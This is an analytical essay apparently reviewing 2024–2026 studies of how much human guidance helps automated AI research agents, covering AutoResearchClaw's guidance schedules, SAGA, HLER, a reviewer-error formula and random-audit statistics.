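The papers became sounder and clearer with human help, but no more important. Both overall scores are well below 5.85, the average for accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024. The co-pilots gave their own papers 2.38 out of 5 for experimental quality, lower than the 3.2 the students had given the autonomous o1-mini papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attributed this to how hard it was to get the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind.

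The two groups of papers were small and had different topics and raters. The co-pilot averages for each kind of topic all fall on quarter points, which suggests that only about four researchers took part. The models are also long out of date. The most durable finding may be that automated reviewers scored the autonomous papers higher than people did, with an average of 6.1 compared with 3.8.

### Seven schedules of guidance

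Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system divides a machine-learning project into 23 stages, and they ran it on the same ten topics with seven schedules of guidance. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Their acceptance rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper, so the last column below counts accepted papers out of all ten topics.

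| Schedule | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Co-pilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Ends of phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

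Guidance at six selected stages, called the co-pilot schedule, did much better than no guidance or guidance at every stage. It combines the two three-stage schedules above it, one covering only stages before the experiment and the other only stages after. Early guidance made projects feasible, for instance by cutting one design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept the claims in line with the measurements, but it couldn't supply measurements that a failed experiment never produced.

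Good guidance helped on one topic, where the system had to compare ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Running alone, the system reported exactly zero bias for all eight methods. The measurements were real, so they passed the check against invented numbers, but they couldn't be used to tell which method was better. With co-pilot guidance to check that the methods gave different results, the system produced a new paper that reported real differences.

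However, no person guided any of these runs. Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions in advance, so the experiment tests the effect of well-chosen advice given at the right moment, but not whether a busy researcher would notice the zeros. The example's scores of 4 and 8 out of 10 also came from the system's own quality gate, one of the six stages where the co-pilot script intervened.

The poor result for guidance at every stage is hard to explain. Liu and colleagues say that each schedule received the same advice at the stages it covered, so the every-stage schedule should have had everything the co-pilot schedule had, plus 17 other interventions, mostly approvals. They think the approvals added noise. With one run per topic, chance could also have contributed.

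In a separate test, Liu and colleagues let the automatic system try each topic three times and kept the best paper. The mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62, higher than under every guided schedule except the co-pilot one, although only three papers reached the acceptance mark. Choosing the highest of three scores selects partly for luck. But a run costs $3 to $15, so two more attempts may well be cheaper than an hour of an expert's time.

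Other comparisons from 2026 found smaller effects or none. Across 25 topics, AutoResearchClaw scored 0.648 out of 1 on the experimental stage alone with co-pilot guidance and 0.596 without it. *PaperClaw* (2026) compares one autonomous paper with one that a person had steered, and an AI judge gave both 7 out of 10. The papers were on different topics, so the tie means little. Another autonomous draft, from a run that had stalled, scored only 3. According to *PaperClaw*, steering would probably help most in stalled runs like this one.

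*Beyond Better Ideas* (October 2026) tested whether people write better research proposals with an AI than with another person. Human reviewers found no significant difference in overall quality, although the proposals written with AI scored higher for correctness and soundness. The paired proposals addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, and the experiment also can't show how an AI would have done alone. The human advantage on the disputed decisions in *Sci∏vot* is more direct evidence for involving people, but that benchmark scored choices between plans, not the research that followed.

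### When a second opinion makes things worse

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it has the wrong baseline. A person with an AI may do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the finding that people and AI together rarely beat the better of the two working alone. They still favour closer collaboration, and suggest that it may look rare partly because studies with people are expensive and researchers have more incentive to build autonomous systems.

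A simple calculation shows how a capable reviewer can do harm. Suppose that an agent makes the right decision in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions, but also overturns a share *s* of its right ones. The review changes the share of right decisions by

(1 − a)c − as

A reviewer who once improved an agent's results can start to make them worse as the agent improves, even if the reviewer is as good as before. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of the agent's wrong decisions (c) and overturns 10 per cent of its right ones (s). If the agent is right 60 per cent of the time, the review raises this by 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, to 82 per cent. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers this to 89 per cent. The break-even point is c / (c + s), or 87.5 per cent.

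The formula gives every decision equal weight, though some matter more than others. A reviewer who makes ten small choices worse but stops one disastrous experiment may be well worth having. The formula also suggests that reviewers should step in only where the agent is often wrong or where they have information the agent lacks.

Interruptions can lower an agent's performance even if nobody overturns its decisions. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini ten complete research tasks. It scored 0.39 working alone. When they encouraged it to ask for help, it asked one question and scored 0.36. When they required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24. Every reply was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the experiment measures the effect of stopping to ask, not the value of human answers. The single question in the second condition also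 suggests that an agent may not detect when it needs help.

### SAGA: who changes the objective

If people should step in only at some points, the choice of objective is an obvious candidate. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe their system SAGA, which designs things such as drugs and materials and can change its objectives as it runs. People can take part in choosing those objectives to different degrees.

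Scientists first state a goal and some initial objectives. For an antibiotic, these were to kill the bacterium *E. coli*, avoid toxicity and differ from existing drugs. SAGA then repeats four steps:

1. A planner proposes objectives and how much weight each should have.
2. An implementer turns them into programs that score a candidate.
3. An optimizer searches for candidates with high scores.
4. An analyser looks for faults in the best candidates and reports back to the planner.

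In co-pilot mode, scientists work with both the planner and the analyser. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis. In autopilot mode, they take no part once the run has started.

Changing the objectives clearly helped. With fixed objectives, the optimizer found molecules with excellent predicted activity that made poor drugs, a common problem when a score stands in for usefulness. On autopilot, the analyser detected that activity was rising as drug-likeness fell, and that many top candidates contained chemical groups the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added an objective for metabolic stability, as a medicinal chemist might have done.

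It is less clear that people were needed for this. SAGA also designed enhancers, DNA sequences that increase gene activity, for use in liver cells. Du and colleagues report that expert feedback markedly improved the biological measures, but autopilot did about as well overall and produced more diverse and more stable sequences. For superhard materials, the three modes performed similarly on all five measures.

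Scientists had chosen these measures, which were mostly computer predictions. In the laboratory, four of 28 antibiotic candidates stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. Only one of the four had little toxicity in human cells at its effective dose. That is a respectable start for a drug search, but these tests did not compare the modes. SAGA's results suggest that people may not have to refine an objective once they have set a good goal. The results don't show that the system could have chosen to work on antibiotics by itself.

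### HLER: two gates in economic research

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, instead put people at the start and end of a project. Their system does economic research on existing datasets. Agents list the variables in a dataset, examine gaps and patterns in the data, and propose research questions. They screen the questions for feasibility, and a researcher picks one. The agents then run the statistics and write a paper, which they review and revise, usually two or three times. Finally, the researcher decides whether the paper is good enough to publish.

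Zhu and Wang ran the system 14 times on three datasets, and 12 runs produced a complete paper. Two researchers judged 69 of its 79 proposed questions (87 per cent) to be feasible. When the same model was given only the name of the dataset and the general field, 34 of 82 questions (41 per cent) were feasible. The others often needed variables that the dataset didn't contain.

This large improvement came from an automated inspection of the data, not from either human gate. Zhu and Wang never ran the system without the gates, so their experiment can't show how much the gates help. The papers' average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 during revision, but the same model wrote and reviewed them. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3, so the choice of question had largely determined how novel the paper could be.

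The gate doesn't guarantee a good choice, though. In the detailed example, the researcher chose the top-ranked of eight questions, which was whether education reduces "the occupational gender gap among rural women in China". As described, the main model related changes in a person's education to changes in the same person's type of work, so it didn't measure a gap between women and men. Few adults change their level of education, so the model also had little variation to use. An economist who spent an hour on the question would probably have reworded it, and might have avoided the three rounds of revision that followed.

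Trehan and Chopra also made decisions at the start and end of their largely automated projects. They asked the researchers who wrote the source papers how good and feasible the ideas were before picking four, and they edited the successful paper twice, the second time to tone down its claims.

### Auditing a random sample

A person who can't take part in every project can still check some of the results at random. A clean sample puts a limit on the error rate, as it did for the ten drafts from Purdue. For n results, the limit is the rate p at which such a sample would still turn up one time in twenty:

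(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 60 random checks find no error, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/60, or 5 per cent. If they find one error, the limit rises to nearly 8 per cent.

The limit hardly depends on the total number of results if the sample is a small part of them. Sixty checks give about the same limit for a million results as for a thousand. The researcher with the growing backlog, who reviews five results a week, would need 12 weeks for the 60 checks but 190 weeks to read all the waiting results.

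The sample has to be random, because the share of faults among suspicious papers is a poor guide to the share among all papers. Pal and Mueller's tool instead sends people to the papers that seem to need a closer look, which may be a better way to find faults. A laboratory might reasonably split its reviewing time equally between the two methods. It would also have to start a new sample whenever it changed the model or the type of project, since the old checks would apply to a different process.

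The limit also depends on the reviewer noticing every error. If a careful reviewer notices nine in ten, the limit after 60 clean checks is 3 / (60 × 0.9), or about 5.6 per cent. For a hurried reviewer who notices three in ten, it is about 17 per cent.

A random audit is likely to miss rare errors. If one result in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 60 has about a 6 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.06). An agent that produces 5,000 results a year would make about five such mistakes, and the audit would most likely find none of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks that found no such mistake. A random audit therefore cannot replace checking every drug dose.

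An audit for correctness doesn't measure usefulness either. All 60 results could be correct but trivial, like most of Aletheia's correct answers to the Erdős problems. Auditors could also rate usefulness, which would show whether the typical result is worth having, but a sample is likely to miss rare breakthroughs as well as rare disasters.

### Setting the aim or holding up the work

Bisht and colleagues argue for human involvement mainly because people set the aims of research and interpret its results. In successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, people chose the objective, decided how to test the answer and worked out what it meant for later research. *pAI/MSc* likewise leaves people to judge whether a result is new, whether the measurements address the question and what a paper is really about. Better execution won't fix a mistake in any of these decisions.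 For example, the eight identical zeros were recorded correctly, and more computing time would only have added to them.

People don't always choose good aims, however. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Bisht and colleagues blame the tools for drawing researchers towards questions with plenty of data. But these scientists chose their own topics, so human control of the aim did not prevent the narrowing. Bisht and colleagues also accept that expert judgement is scarce enough to limit the rate of progress, and that scientific careers reward safe projects.

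The case against involvement rests on that scarcity. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their agents produced far more once people stopped supervising each step. AI reviewers rate papers from Nam and colleagues' automated system as highly as accepted conference papers, though below those that conferences single out. Waiting for people also takes up a larger share of a project's time as agents get faster. A run of HLER takes about 25 minutes. If the researcher takes a day to respond at each of its two gates, the project takes two days, more than 100 times as long, and an agent ten times as fast would shorten that by less than half an hour.

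The researcher's attention limits output more than waiting time does, because the agents can work on other projects while they wait. If each of the two gates takes half an hour, one researcher can handle about 40 projects in a 40-hour week, however fast the agents are. Approving every stage would cut that number sharply, and neither the scripted schedules nor the error formula gives much reason to expect better papers in return. Spending the whole hour on the first gate would leave no time to check the claims at the end, but an economist with a full hour might have noticed that the gender gap analysis included no men.
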